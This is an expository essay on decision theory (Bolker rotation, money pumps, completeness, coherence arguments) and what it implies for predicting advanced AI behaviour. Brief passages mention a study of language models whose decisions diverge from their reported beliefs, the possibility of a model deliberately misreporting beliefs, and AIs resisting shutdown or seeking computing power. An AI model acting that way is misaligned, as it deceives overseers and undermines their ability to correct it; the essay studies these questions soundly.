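The bystander would learn a little more from knowing that an agent follows the causal rule, because rotation preserves only the ranking by desirability. Suppose one path is worth 0.1 in both worlds, the other is worth 0.9 in Left World and −0.9 in Right World, and all four combinations are equally likely. An agent following either rule takes the safe path. After a 30-degree rotation, the safe path still has the higher desirability, 0.72 against 0.58. But an agent following the causal rule weights each path's results by its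 overall credence in each world, and with the rotated numbers it would value the risky path at about 0.99 and the safe path at 0.72. The rotated description therefore doesn't fit a causal agent that takes the safe path.

### Is the denominator a probability?

Another commenter doubted that rotation shows anything about belief. They argued that many numerical scales fit any given ranking, so if we write one of them as a ratio, we should expect other ratios to fit the same ranking, and we have no justification for calling the denominator "probability".

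This objection has a partial answer. Most ways of writing a scale as a ratio would not satisfy averaging, which requires that the numerator and denominator both add up across incompatible propositions and that the denominator always be positive. Bolker's axioms guarantee that such a ratio exists, and few rankings satisfy them by accident. But a quantity can add up like a probability without being what the agent believes. The *Notes to Decision Theory* raise the same doubt about Savage, whose credences are unique only among descriptions that use expected utility. An agent with the right preferences might still have quite different beliefs, though the notes add that its beliefs and desires would be the best explanation of preferences that fit so well.

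Traders price assets with probabilities that need not match anyone's beliefs. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump equally likely, but an extra pound is worth twice as much to her in a slump. She will pay twice as much for a promise of one pound in a slump as for a promise of one pound in a boom. So will someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks a slump twice as likely as a boom. Traders use the second person's probabilities, 2/3 for a slump and 1/3 for a boom, and call them risk-neutral. In an idealised market, prices determine a single set of risk-neutral probabilities, whereas one person's preferences between propositions usually fit a range of credences.

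A commenter on Demski's post worked out that a rotation can also turn a difference in attitude to risk into a difference in belief. Someone who values money at face value, offered either 1 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of paying 3 or 0, chooses the gamble because it is worth 1.5 to her. A more cautious person, whose utility for an amount M is M / (1 + M), values 1 at 0.5 and 3 at 0.75. If he thinks the gamble has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.6 to him and he chooses it too. His credences are hers multiplied by 1 + M and rescaled to sum to 1, which is the formula above with c = 1.

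Demski largely agreed with a reader who suggested that the arrows were an aid to intuition. He didn't intend them to model real agents. Looking back, he thought the useful lesson from them was that expected values don't need an underlying utility function. He also found it easier to compare two events than two complete descriptions of the world, and thought people normally judge by comparing events.

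### Evidence from outside the preferences

The two descriptions of the traveller give different answers when she faces odds that she accepts. Suppose we ask what chance of the city, with the badlands otherwise, she would find as good as a certain visit to the village. The answer is 75 per cent on the original numbers. It is about 45 per cent on the rotated numbers, because 0.45 × 3.73 + 0.55 × (−0.27) is about 1.5.

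A defender of the rotated description could answer that the lottery is just another proposition, so rotation applies to it too. He would then have to say that she gives heads a credence of only 0.21 when a fair coin sends her to the city on heads and to the badlands on tails. We can infer what she wants from the lottery only if we assume that she believes the stated odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built this assumption into their theory, and it is usually reasonable for a coin that she has examined herself.

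Even with lotteries, an observer may still learn little in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected utility, then tried to recover their characteristics from their choices. He could estimate how reliably an agent followed its expected utilities but could barely separate its beliefs from its utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Given enough data, choices between lotteries with known odds should identify the utilities. But when he replaced some of the uncertain choices with such lotteries, keeping the total number the same, his margin of error for the utilities shrank by less than 1 per cent. He leaves the design of more informative lotteries to later work.

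A second remedy is to start with beliefs as well as preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that the agent ranks propositions both by how likely they are and by how desirable they are. If the two rankings meet his axioms, they determine a single probability function, and desirabilities that are unique except for their zero and unit. Joyce thinks the laws of rational belief should not be derived from those of rational desire, because doing so requires implausible assumptions about preferences, such as Savage's assumption that agents have preferences over impossible acts. He does not see it as a defect that Bolker's theorem can leave several probability functions compatible with the same preferences.

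A single comparison would be enough to fix the traveller's credences. If she judges the city and the badlands equally likely, c must be zero, because any other value raises one credence and lowers the other. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* proves a related result for finite rankings, where Bolker's theorem does not apply. Under its conditions, a preference ranking and a confidence ranking together fix a unique probability function, which can contain more information than the confidence ranking alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley recovered unique credences from preferences alone in 1998 by adding "if … then" propositions, and some axioms about them, to Jeffrey's theory. Neither approach satisfies an economist who wants every claim about belief to rest on choices between ordinary options, and the encyclopedia suggests that this is one reason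 economists have neglected Jeffrey's theory.

An observer can also ask an agent what it believes, or have it make predictions and compare them with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave language models facts about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

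Yamin and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they report, without assuming any particular utilities. If a model does, someone who knows the reported probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the model's decision. As the reported probability rises, the model's decisions should also shift consistently towards those that make more sense for a sick patient. All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, so the decisions contained information that the reports left out. The failures were often small. Knowing the decision reduced errors in predicting the disease by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one clearly failed.

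Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have made the same decisions. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. They also had to exclude utilities that depend on the patient's symptoms, because an agent with such utilities could make any decisions at all without having beliefs about the disease. This is a version of the traveller's ambiguity, and they resolve it by convention, counting as belief whatever part of the model's behaviour carries information about the disease.

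### Merging agents that disagree

Demski saw one practical use for the arrows in combining the preferences of several agents that want to act together. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if people assign the same probabilities, any group preference that obeys expected utility theory and respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Respecting unanimity, also called the Pareto condition, means that the group prefers A to B whenever some members do and none prefers B.

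Andrew Critch showed that the result becomes more complicated if the members have different beliefs. Suppose two partners are planning tomorrow's work, and one is 90 per cent sure that it will rain while the other is only 10 per cent sure. Both can expect to gain from a plan that gives more weight to whoever turns out to be right, because each thinks they will probably be that person. The weights on their utilities therefore have to change with the evidence, so the partners cannot simply use a fixed average of their beliefs and a fixed average of their utilities.

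Demski suggested adding the partners' arrows instead, though he said he hadn't worked this out in detail. This gives the right answer for the partners. If they agree beforehand on how likely each plan is, and the choice of plan tells them nothing about the weather, the sum weights the first partner's desirabilities by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry.

For propositions in general, adding arrows can override a unanimous preference.

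| | First partner's credence | First partner's desirability | Second partner's credence | Second partner's desirability | Desirability after adding arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.2 |

Both partners prefer A, but B ranks higher in the sum. The combined desirability is an average weighted by each partner's credence in the proposition, and A is the option that the less enthusiastic partner finds more likely. Demski's suggestion therefore works only if the partners assign the same credences to the options they are choosing between.

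Broome had already studied when Harsanyi's theorem holds in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. He assumed that the group ranking obeys Bolker's axioms and the Pareto condition, and that the members' preferences are at least slightly independent of one another. With everyone's v set to zero at certainty, he showed that the group's v must be a weighted sum of the members' v. This supports adding the vertical coordinates. Harsanyi's full conclusion, that desirabilities themselves add up, holds only if the members' credences agree or some rotation makes them agree.

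Broome needed two strong assumptions to guarantee agreement. Everyone's desirabilities must be unbounded above and below, and for every prospect in one person's ranking, there must be another that is equally good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else. For example, most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, so for each of them there must be something equally terrible that leaves everyone else indifferent. Under these assumptions, members with different credences can't have a group ranking that meets both of Harsanyi's requirements, so adding their arrows will not produce one.

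Without the second assumption, adding arrows can work even when rotation is impossible. In one of Broome's examples, a dart lands on a line from 0 to 1, and the prospects get better without limit towards one end and worse without limit towards the other. Two people give the left half credences of 0.375 and 0.625. The average of their arrows describes a group that gives the left half a credence of 0.5 and never overrides a unanimous preference. But the group's desirabilities are not the sum of the two people's, whatever units we choose.

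The freedom to rotate made Harsanyi's theorem harder to prove. Broome had expected it to help, since it allows more ways of writing each person's desirabilities. He suspected that other versions of the theorem succeed partly because they use preferences over impossible gambles to fix credences and utilities tightly. If so, the conclusion that a group must add up its members' utilities may depend on requiring the group to be consistent about those gambles too.

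## An AI offered a chain of trades: do money pumps force a utility function?

Bolker's theorem applies to agents whose preferences obey his axioms. Anyone who uses a theorem of this kind to predict how an advanced AI will behave needs a reason to expect the AI's preferences to obey the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values, and a capable AI won't let this happen.

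### From lost pennies to a utility function

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this argument into AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. A write-up of his talk on the subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), makes the stronger claim that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, meaning that it could lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, gave a longer popular version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which presents expected utility as what remains once an agent stops defeating its own purposes.

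The argument has six steps:

1. An agent's preferences are about outcomes and lotteries over outcomes.
2. If its preferences break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, someone can offer it a money pump, a series of trades that it will accept one by one and that will foreseeably leave it worse off by its own standards.
3. A sufficiently capable AI will not accept such a series of trades.
4. Therefore its preferences will obey the axioms.
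5. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms ranks its options by the expected value of some utility function over outcomes.
6. Therefore a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximises expected utility over outcomes.

Step 5 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as if they also proved step 2. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all connect a set of axioms to a numerical description, and none of them involves trades or losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms leads to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, which could be false.

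Some readers thought Thornley's title was wrong, since the theorems exist and describe agents that are coherent in some sense. This is partly a dispute about wording. Step 2 is the claim that matters for predicting an AI, and we have to check it one axiom at a time.

### Charging for a cycle

Yudkowsky's first example is a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice. He pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. He ends up with mushroom again and is a penny poorer. If he pays a penny for every swap, a seller who repeats the cycle a hundred times makes three dollars.

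According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, this simple form of the argument has a serious flaw, because the man may foresee the trades. Suppose he knows that the seller will offer pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, for a penny each, and will leave as soon as he refuses. He can predict that if he holds the onion slice, he will swap it for mushroom. Accepting onion therefore means ending up with mushroom, and he prefers pineapple to mushroom. So he buys the pineapple slice and refuses the onion, which leaves him with a slice he prefers to the one he started with.

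A seller can get round this by charging at the start. Suppose the man already has the onion slice, and the seller explains the whole plan:

1. He can pay a penny now to keep the onion slice and hear no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for pineapple, which also ends the offers.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap it for mushroom.

At the last step he would take mushroom, because he prefers it to onion. At the step before, he would take pineapple, because he prefers it to the mushroom slice he would otherwise end up with. So if he refuses to pay, he will get pineapple. He prefers onion to pineapple by more than a penny, so he pays. He could have kept both the onion slice and the penny by refusing every trade, but he would have had to turn down mushroom at the last step, against his own preference. Foresight doesn't help him, and this is the best evidence that a capable agent's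 preferences will contain no cycles.

Yudkowsky then moves from cycles to prices. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. He argues that if no set of relative prices is consistent with a person's trades, some other set of trades would have left that person with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

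A reader of Yudkowsky's essay found values under which Alice gains from all three trades. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, the value of her holdings starts at −23 and rises to −21, −18 and then −17. Yudkowsky had said that his conclusion holds only if she wants more fruit. The example shows how much a money pump argument depends on knowing what counts as a loss for the agent.

### A price for "A or B"

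We can now replace outcomes with propositions. The pump against cycles still works for any propositions that someone can bring about and sell. The pump against violations of independence applies to fewer preferences, because a Jeffrey–Bolker agent doesn't rank arbitrary lotteries. The corresponding rule is averaging, and we can build a pump against an agent that breaks it.

Suppose A and B are incompatible, D(A) = 6 and D(B) = 2, but the agent values "A or B" at 8. It has a contract under which a supplier will bring about A. A seller offers to replace this with a contract for "A or B", for a fee that lowers the value of whatever happens by 1. The agent signs because 8 − 1 = 7 is more than 6. It ends up with something worth 5 if A happens or 1 if B happens, both less than the 6 it gave up.

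This result doesn't depend on the agent's credences or on which rotated description of its preferences we choose, because the pump requires only that A with the fee and B with the fee both rank below A. Valuing "A or B" below both A and B is just as harmful. If the agent values "A or B" at 1, it will exchange it for something worth 1.5, even though A and B are each worth more than that.

The pump relies on assumptions that the framework doesn't supply. Someone must be able to bring A about, which rules out propositions such as "it will be sunny tomorrow". The new contract must change nothing except which of A and B happens. A person who enjoys surprises might pay for "a book or a scarf" when she could have the book for certain, but she isn't violating averaging, because "a book, as a surprise" is a different proposition from "a book".

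The offer must also carry no relevant information. Suppose a woman owns painting A, which she valued at 6 yesterday, and a dealer offers to swap it for "A or B", where B is another painting. She infers that the dealer knows something, and now values A at 9 and B at 7. If she thinks she is equally likely to get either, "A or B" is worth 8 to her. An observer who compares this 8 with yesterday's 6 will think she has broken the rule, but she refuses the swap because A is now worth 9 to her.

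Averaging also requires "A or B" to have a particular value between 2 and 6, set by the agent's odds. With A worth 6 and B worth 2, suppose the agent will bet at even odds on which of them will happen if one does. "A or B" should then be worth 4, but the agent values it at 5 and gives up something worth 4.9 to get it. The seller adds an even-odds bet that costs the agent 2 if A happens and pays it 2 if B happens. The agent ends up with 4 either way, after giving up 4.9.

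This time the agent can avoid a certain loss without changing any of its values. With the bet added, both possibilities in "A or B" are worth 4, so the agent should value the combination at 4. It values "A or B" without the bet at 5, so it refuses the bet. It faces a certain loss only if it judges the bet separately from what it already holds. Its value of 5 is still not sensible, since by its own odds it gave up 4.9 for something worth 4 on average. But a wrong value between 2 and 6 leads only to an average loss, whereas a value above 6 or below 2 leads to a certain loss in a single trade.

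### Changing one's mind

Suppose a traveller is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the possible results have these desirabilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 4 | 3 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 5 |

In the morning her credence in rain is 0.6, so having an umbrella is worth 3.6 and going without is worth 2. She hires one for a fee worth 0.5. Then a forecast lowers her credence in rain to 0.2. Having the umbrella is now worth 3.2 and going without is worth 4, so she pays another 0.5 to return it early. She again has no umbrella, and she has paid a total of 1 in fees.

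Her trades look like the pizza eater's, but she has made no mistake. A Jeffrey–Bolker ranking describes an agent's preferences given its present credences, so "I have an umbrella" can rank above "I have no umbrella" in the morning and below it at noon. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the odds are part of each option, so her preferences stay the same, but she faces a different pair of lotteries at noon than in the morning.

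We can still test whether she is consistent over time. In the morning she could already rank "no umbrella, and the forecast is good" above "umbrella, and the forecast is good", and her preference at noon agrees. If she had preferred the umbrella given a good forecast, and then handed it back when the good forecast came, her plans and choices would have conflicted. The corresponding mistake about belief is to update credences by a rule other than conditioning on the evidence, and a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who does this.

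To identify a money pump, an observer therefore has to know both the AI's trades and what the AI learned between them. This is why money-pump arguments usually specify that the agent knows all the offers in advance.

### Axioms that trades do not reach

Bolker's theorem also requires impartiality, the condition that different tests of whether two propositions are equally probable must agree. Suppose an agent values four mutually incompatible propositions, with A and B at 4, C at 10 and F at 0. It values both "A or C" and "B or C" at 6, as if it thought A and B were each twice as likely as C. But it values "A or F" at 3 and "B or F" at 2, as if it thought A was three times as likely as F, and B only as likely as F. A and B are therefore equally probable by the first test, but A is three times as probable as B by the second. All these values satisfy betweenness.

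A bookmaker could offer this agent four bets, each at the fair odds implied by one of the agent's values. He calls off a bet if neither of its two propositions comes true.

| Bet | If A | If B | If C | If F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C, at 2 to 1 | −1 | | +2 | |
| B against C, at 2 to 1 | | +1 | −2 | |
| A against F, at 3 to 1 | +0.5 | | | −1.5 |
| B against F, at 1 to 1 | | −1.5 | | +1.5 |
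| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that accepts all four can't gain and may lose, but its preferences don't require it to accept them. We infer its odds from its values for four propositions, and those odds may change when the prizes change. Assuming that it has one set of odds for all stakes is roughly the same as assuming impartiality. Bolker's remark that his impartiality axiom is a disguise for arbitrary gambles therefore applies to this defence of it too.

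Other attempts to derive the axioms from money pumps also leave some of them unjustified. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* offers a generalised Dutch book argument for evidential decision theory, but its author knew of no such argument that justified all the common axioms. The closest was Stuart Armstrong's result that immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without continuity. *Money pumping* uses money pumps to argue for some of the axioms but assumes completeness and continuity.

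No money pump can show that an agent's stock of propositions must be atomless. The publisher considers only four cases, so her stock is not atomless, yet she is immune to pumps. Her credences and desirabilities obey averaging, and each trade she accepts leaves her expected value at least as high as before, so no series of trades can be certain to leave her worse off. Her example also shows that immunity doesn't require an infinite stock.

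A trader could still profit from someone who lacks a concept. If the diamond-making AI has never heard of isotopes, a trader who knows that carbon-13 diamonds sell for more can buy them from it at the ordinary price. But the AI couldn't have foreseen this loss from what it knew, so its preferences aren't at fault.

### Cycles nobody can sell

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* asked Herrmann how a cyclic preference would appear in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The commenter wanted to describe agents that start with cyclic or incomplete preferences and then modify themselves to become consistent. Herrmann answered that the standard theory assumes consistency, but that one can keep propositions as the objects of preference and weaken the axioms. He knew of no work on cycles in this framework except in group choice theory, where they arise naturally. For example, a group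 of three people voting by majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each member's preferences are consistent. He also thought it would be worth adapting existing measures of how incoherent a gambler is.

An agent can't lose anything through trade because of a preference cycle among propositions that nobody controls, since no seller can deliver "the Riemann hypothesis is true" in exchange for "it will rain on Tuesday". A participant in another online discussion suggested that the agent instead wastes thinking time while it deliberates. It starts with A as its default, switches to B because it prefers B to A, then to C because it prefers C to B, then back to A because it prefers A to C, and repeats. This version needs no seller and applies to any proposition the agent can compare with another.

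It also proves less, because the agent can leave the loop either by treating A, B and C as equally good, as the participant recommended, or by setting itself a time limit. The agent also has a reason to remove a cycle only when it compares all three propositions, and an AI may never compare most of the propositions it can consider.

Demski accepted that this is a weakness of the framework. In his post on rotation, he wrote that requiring a preference between any two events "might be a little absurd" and asked whether anyone could connect the framework to the complete class theorem, which requires only preferences about things the agent can control.

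The complete class theorem concerns tables like the one for the umbrella. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every set of circumstances and better in some. If the traveller could also take a raincoat, worth 2 in rain and 3 if it stays dry, the umbrella would dominate it. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it has the highest expected value under some probabilities that are above zero for every set of circumstances. The raincoat isn't the best choice under any such probabilities. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay thought that critics spend too much time on von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that this theorem and Savage's are the important ones. But Thornley points out that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so we can't use it to argue for them.

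The theorem would also be hard to connect to Jeffrey's theory, because the table treats the circumstances as independent of the policy. In the twins case, acting nasty has a better outcome whatever the twin does, so it dominates acting nice, but an agent that follows the evidential rule acts nice. That agent would therefore be incoherent by the theorem's standard. To avoid this, we would have to limit the table to circumstances about which the agent's policy gives it no evidence, which brings back the separation between acts and states that Jeffrey removed.

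### Gaps in the ranking

The largest dispute about step 2 concerns completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. (This is separate from Bolker's requirement that the stock of propositions be complete.) Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even if it always has to choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. She has a gap in her preferences. No utility function can represent them, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, she would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

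A seller can try to exploit the gap. She has the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She has no preference between the album and what she has, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg for the album, and again she may accept. She ends up with only the egg, although she could have kept the dollar too.

Unlike the pizza eater, she never has to accept a trade that leads to this. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she will keep the album, which violates none of her preferences because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He proves that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. She would not have given up the egg and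 the dollar unless something not worse was available later, and she can always choose that.

The missing axiom proposed in a reply to Thornley's post is that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, the seller will swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle, and the agent will have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy objects to the second swap because of what it gave up earlier.

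The dispute is mainly over whether what an agent should choose now depends only on what it can still get. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest defence of the axioms, assumes that it does. Thornley's policy violates this principle, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), take the policy as a reason to doubt the principle. They report that Petersen formalised the policy as a choice rule under which agents with incomplete preferences cannot be money-pumped. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they are also in doubt if completeness fails. The pump against the pizza eater is not in doubt, because his three preferences are all strict and leave no gap for the policy to use.

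The Jeffrey–Bolker framework easily allows gaps in an agent's preferences. We can describe an agent by several pairs of P and D and say that it prefers one proposition to another only if every pair ranks it higher. Suppose two pairs both give the egg 5 and the egg with a dollar 5.1, but one gives the album 4 and the other gives it 6. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. Each pair obeys averaging, so if the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" between them, and the pump with the 8 doesn't work on it. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking. This agent meets that requirement, since either pair provides such a ranking. Herrmann referred his commenter to a paper by Bradley that treats incomplete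 attitudes this way and distinguishes several sources of them, including ignorance.

Philosophers have continued to look for money pumps against agents of this kind. According to a 2026 argument, agents that are more cautious when they don't know the odds will, under general conditions, give up something they could have kept and get nothing in return. Some theories describe this caution as incomplete preference. If the argument succeeds, it probably also applies to Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents, which judge a plan by its worst expected result.

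### Missed gains

A capable agent may still need more than immunity to money pumps. John Wentworth suggested modeling a system with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accepts a trade only if none of them objects. A market works somewhat like this. Nobody can drain it by trading in circles, but no single utility function over its total goods describes it, because its choices also depend on who currently holds what. Wentworth argued that Dutch book theorems don't cover such systems because they assume an agent has no internal state.

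Nate Soares, who later wrote up a debate with Wentworth about this, illustrated Wentworth's point with a market of two members. One trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each trade leaves one member worse off, so the market rejects both. That market can't be drained, but it misses a sure gain, since the two trades together would give Alice two peppers at no loss to Bob.

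Soares agreed that a system can be immune to money pumps without having a utility function, and that one also has to assume it won't pass up free gains. He argued that capable agents would satisfy this condition. In his example, Alice and Bob, the members of a market, would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each a pepper better off. He argued that the same point holds without side payments. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the market will be offered a trade that gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, or the reverse. If each member vetoes any trade that costs them a dollar, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects to gain almost 500,000 dollars.

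This gives a better argument for completeness than any pump. Suppose the subagents have the same credences, can plan for every possible offer, and can use chance to choose between plans. If no other plan would give all of them a higher expected utility, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, a result close to Harsanyi's theorem about groups. An AI that planned this well would act as if it had one complete ranking, although its original preferences would not determine the weights. If the subagents had different credences, the weights would shift with the evidence, as Critch showed for partners who disagree about the weather.

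But it is an argument from efficiency, and an agent can ignore it without defeating its own purposes. In Soares's write-up, Wentworth points out that many real systems, such as bacteria, are hard to drain of resources and still pass up gains. Soares accepted this about existing systems, but expected an AI powerful enough to matter to do better. Designers may also want an AI's preferences to have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI acting for people who haven't decided between two ways of life should perhaps not decide for them, and Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. If an AI has an incentive to fill its gaps, these designs need some way to stop it from doing so.

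### Whether a capable AI would bother

Step 3 assumes that capable AIs will avoid dominated series of trades. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise it, Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* argues that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. An agent that meets few sellers loses little by keeping inconsistent preferences. Competition may protect it further, since sellers competing to trade with it would drive down one another's profits.

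Obeying the axioms also has a computational drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no efficient procedure makes choices that both obey the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function can approximately maximise it while breaking the axioms, or obey the axioms, which protects it from money pumps but leaves it worse at getting what it values. More computing power lets an agent solve larger problems exactly but doesn't remove this limit.

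Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He accepted that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argued that if a machine is much more capable than we are, we won't be able to find its remaining mistakes, so we may as well treat it as coherent. This is reasonable advice for someone who might trade against such a machine, but it helps its builders less, because they may need to know its inconsistencies to predict how it will resolve them.

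An AI's makers might also train it to be consistent whether or not anyone would exploit it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training penalties for language models whose behaviour no objective could rationalise. It presents these penalties as a complement to other training signals, because coherence doesn't restrict which objective the behaviour serves.

### The argument that holds

With these corrections, the argument becomes:

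1. Take the propositions that an AI can trade, where someone can bring each of them about, a fee makes each of them worse for the AI, and an offer tells it nothing relevant.
2. Suppose the AI foresees the offers, predicts its own later choices, and never ends up with something it ranks below what it could have had.
3. Then its strict preferences among these propositions contain no cycles, and it never ranks "A or B" above both or below both.
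4. Suppose it also bets at one set of credences whatever the stakes, and plans so well that it misses no gain that it could expect by all of its standards at once.
5. Then it trades as if it ranked these propositions by their expected value, on a single scale.

The first three steps require little more than foresight and a wish not to waste resources. The fourth is a stronger assumption about competence, and an AI could be dangerous without meeting it. Even if the AI meets it, the conclusion covers only what the AI can trade. It doesn't follow that the AI has preferences between complete descriptions of the physical world, which no one could offer it.

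## The robot that only twitches: what coherence says about goals

Even if an AI's trades were perfectly consistent, we would still not know what it wanted. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. The robot doesn't seem to want anything, yet it maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* works for any agent. An agent's policy determines which action it takes after each possible history. For each history, the construction gives a score of 1 to the action the policy selects and 0 to every other action. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy scores as much. For the robot, twitching scores 1 and everything else 0.

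The scores need adjusting if the robot can stop running. Suppose someone will switch it off after three more steps unless it locks the door on the next step, in which case it will run for a hundred. Twitching throughout scores 3, while locking the door and then twitching scores 99, so a robot that just twitches isn't maximising this function. A commenter who had published the construction earlier fixed this by stopping the points as soon as the agent departs from the policy, so that locking the door scores 0.

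Shah also described an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that looks up its action in a huge random table. No seller can exploit these agents, because it isn't clear what they would count as a loss. They need not be stupid either, since the twitching robot might contain an accurate model of the world that has no influence on its movements. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a thing, but this is a fact about the people who build AIs and doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

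Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does have content, but most of its axioms concern lotteries, and someone who sees only which history an agent brings about never sees it choose between lotteries. The only remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences contain no cycles, and we can always meet it by ranking the actual history first. On Shah's account, the theorem describes how an agent should combine the beliefs and preferences it already has, and gives an agent without preferences no reason to acquire any.

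### A round trip through three cities

One could try to rule out the robot's utility function by requiring utility to depend on the state of the world at a given time. Richard Ngo examined this option in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using the example of an agent that pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends on states, the agent has paid 150 dollars to end up where it began. If it depends on whole histories, the agent may value the round trip itself.

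Yudkowsky treats a journey like this as a mistake, so he must be assuming that the agent's preferences are over states. But no theorem requires an agent to value states, and Ngo pointed out that many reasonable goals aren't preferences over states. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in any one year may not include a reliable record of whether anyone read it in earlier years. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

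The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, since she is older and remembers the trip. She can care a great deal about these differences without violating any axiom, so we can call the trip a mistake only if we assume that they don't matter to her. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead use Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness, which applies to anything that seems to aim at something. He later added that he no longer trusted his two definitions of coherent behaviour, one for states and one for histories, but still believed the broad argument.

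### Are simple utility functions the ones that matter?

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he compared two programs that predict the robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and searches for the action that maximises a function that rewards exactly the consequences of twitching. The second program is longer but predicts nothing more. For a chess program, though, asking what would win is usually an easier way to predict the next move than tracing the code.

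Fernandez therefore proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser. The choice of programming language changes program length by at most a fixed amount. He expected most systems more intelligent than people to meet this test, and to seek computing power and protection from being switched off.

Shah replied that the test proves too much. Many of his relatives do best by thinking of a laptop as a thing that wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. He also thought that Fernandez had rested the case for AI risk on goals, as Shah was asking people to do. Another commenter pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI meets the test, we have to work out how it would behave, and by then we can see directly whether it would deceive us.

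A neural network's calculations probably minimise some fairly concise mathematical function of its internal quantities. That function would compress the network's behaviour well, but we could learn almost nothing from it about what the system would do to the world. Fernandez's test is therefore useful mainly when the utility function refers to things outside the system.

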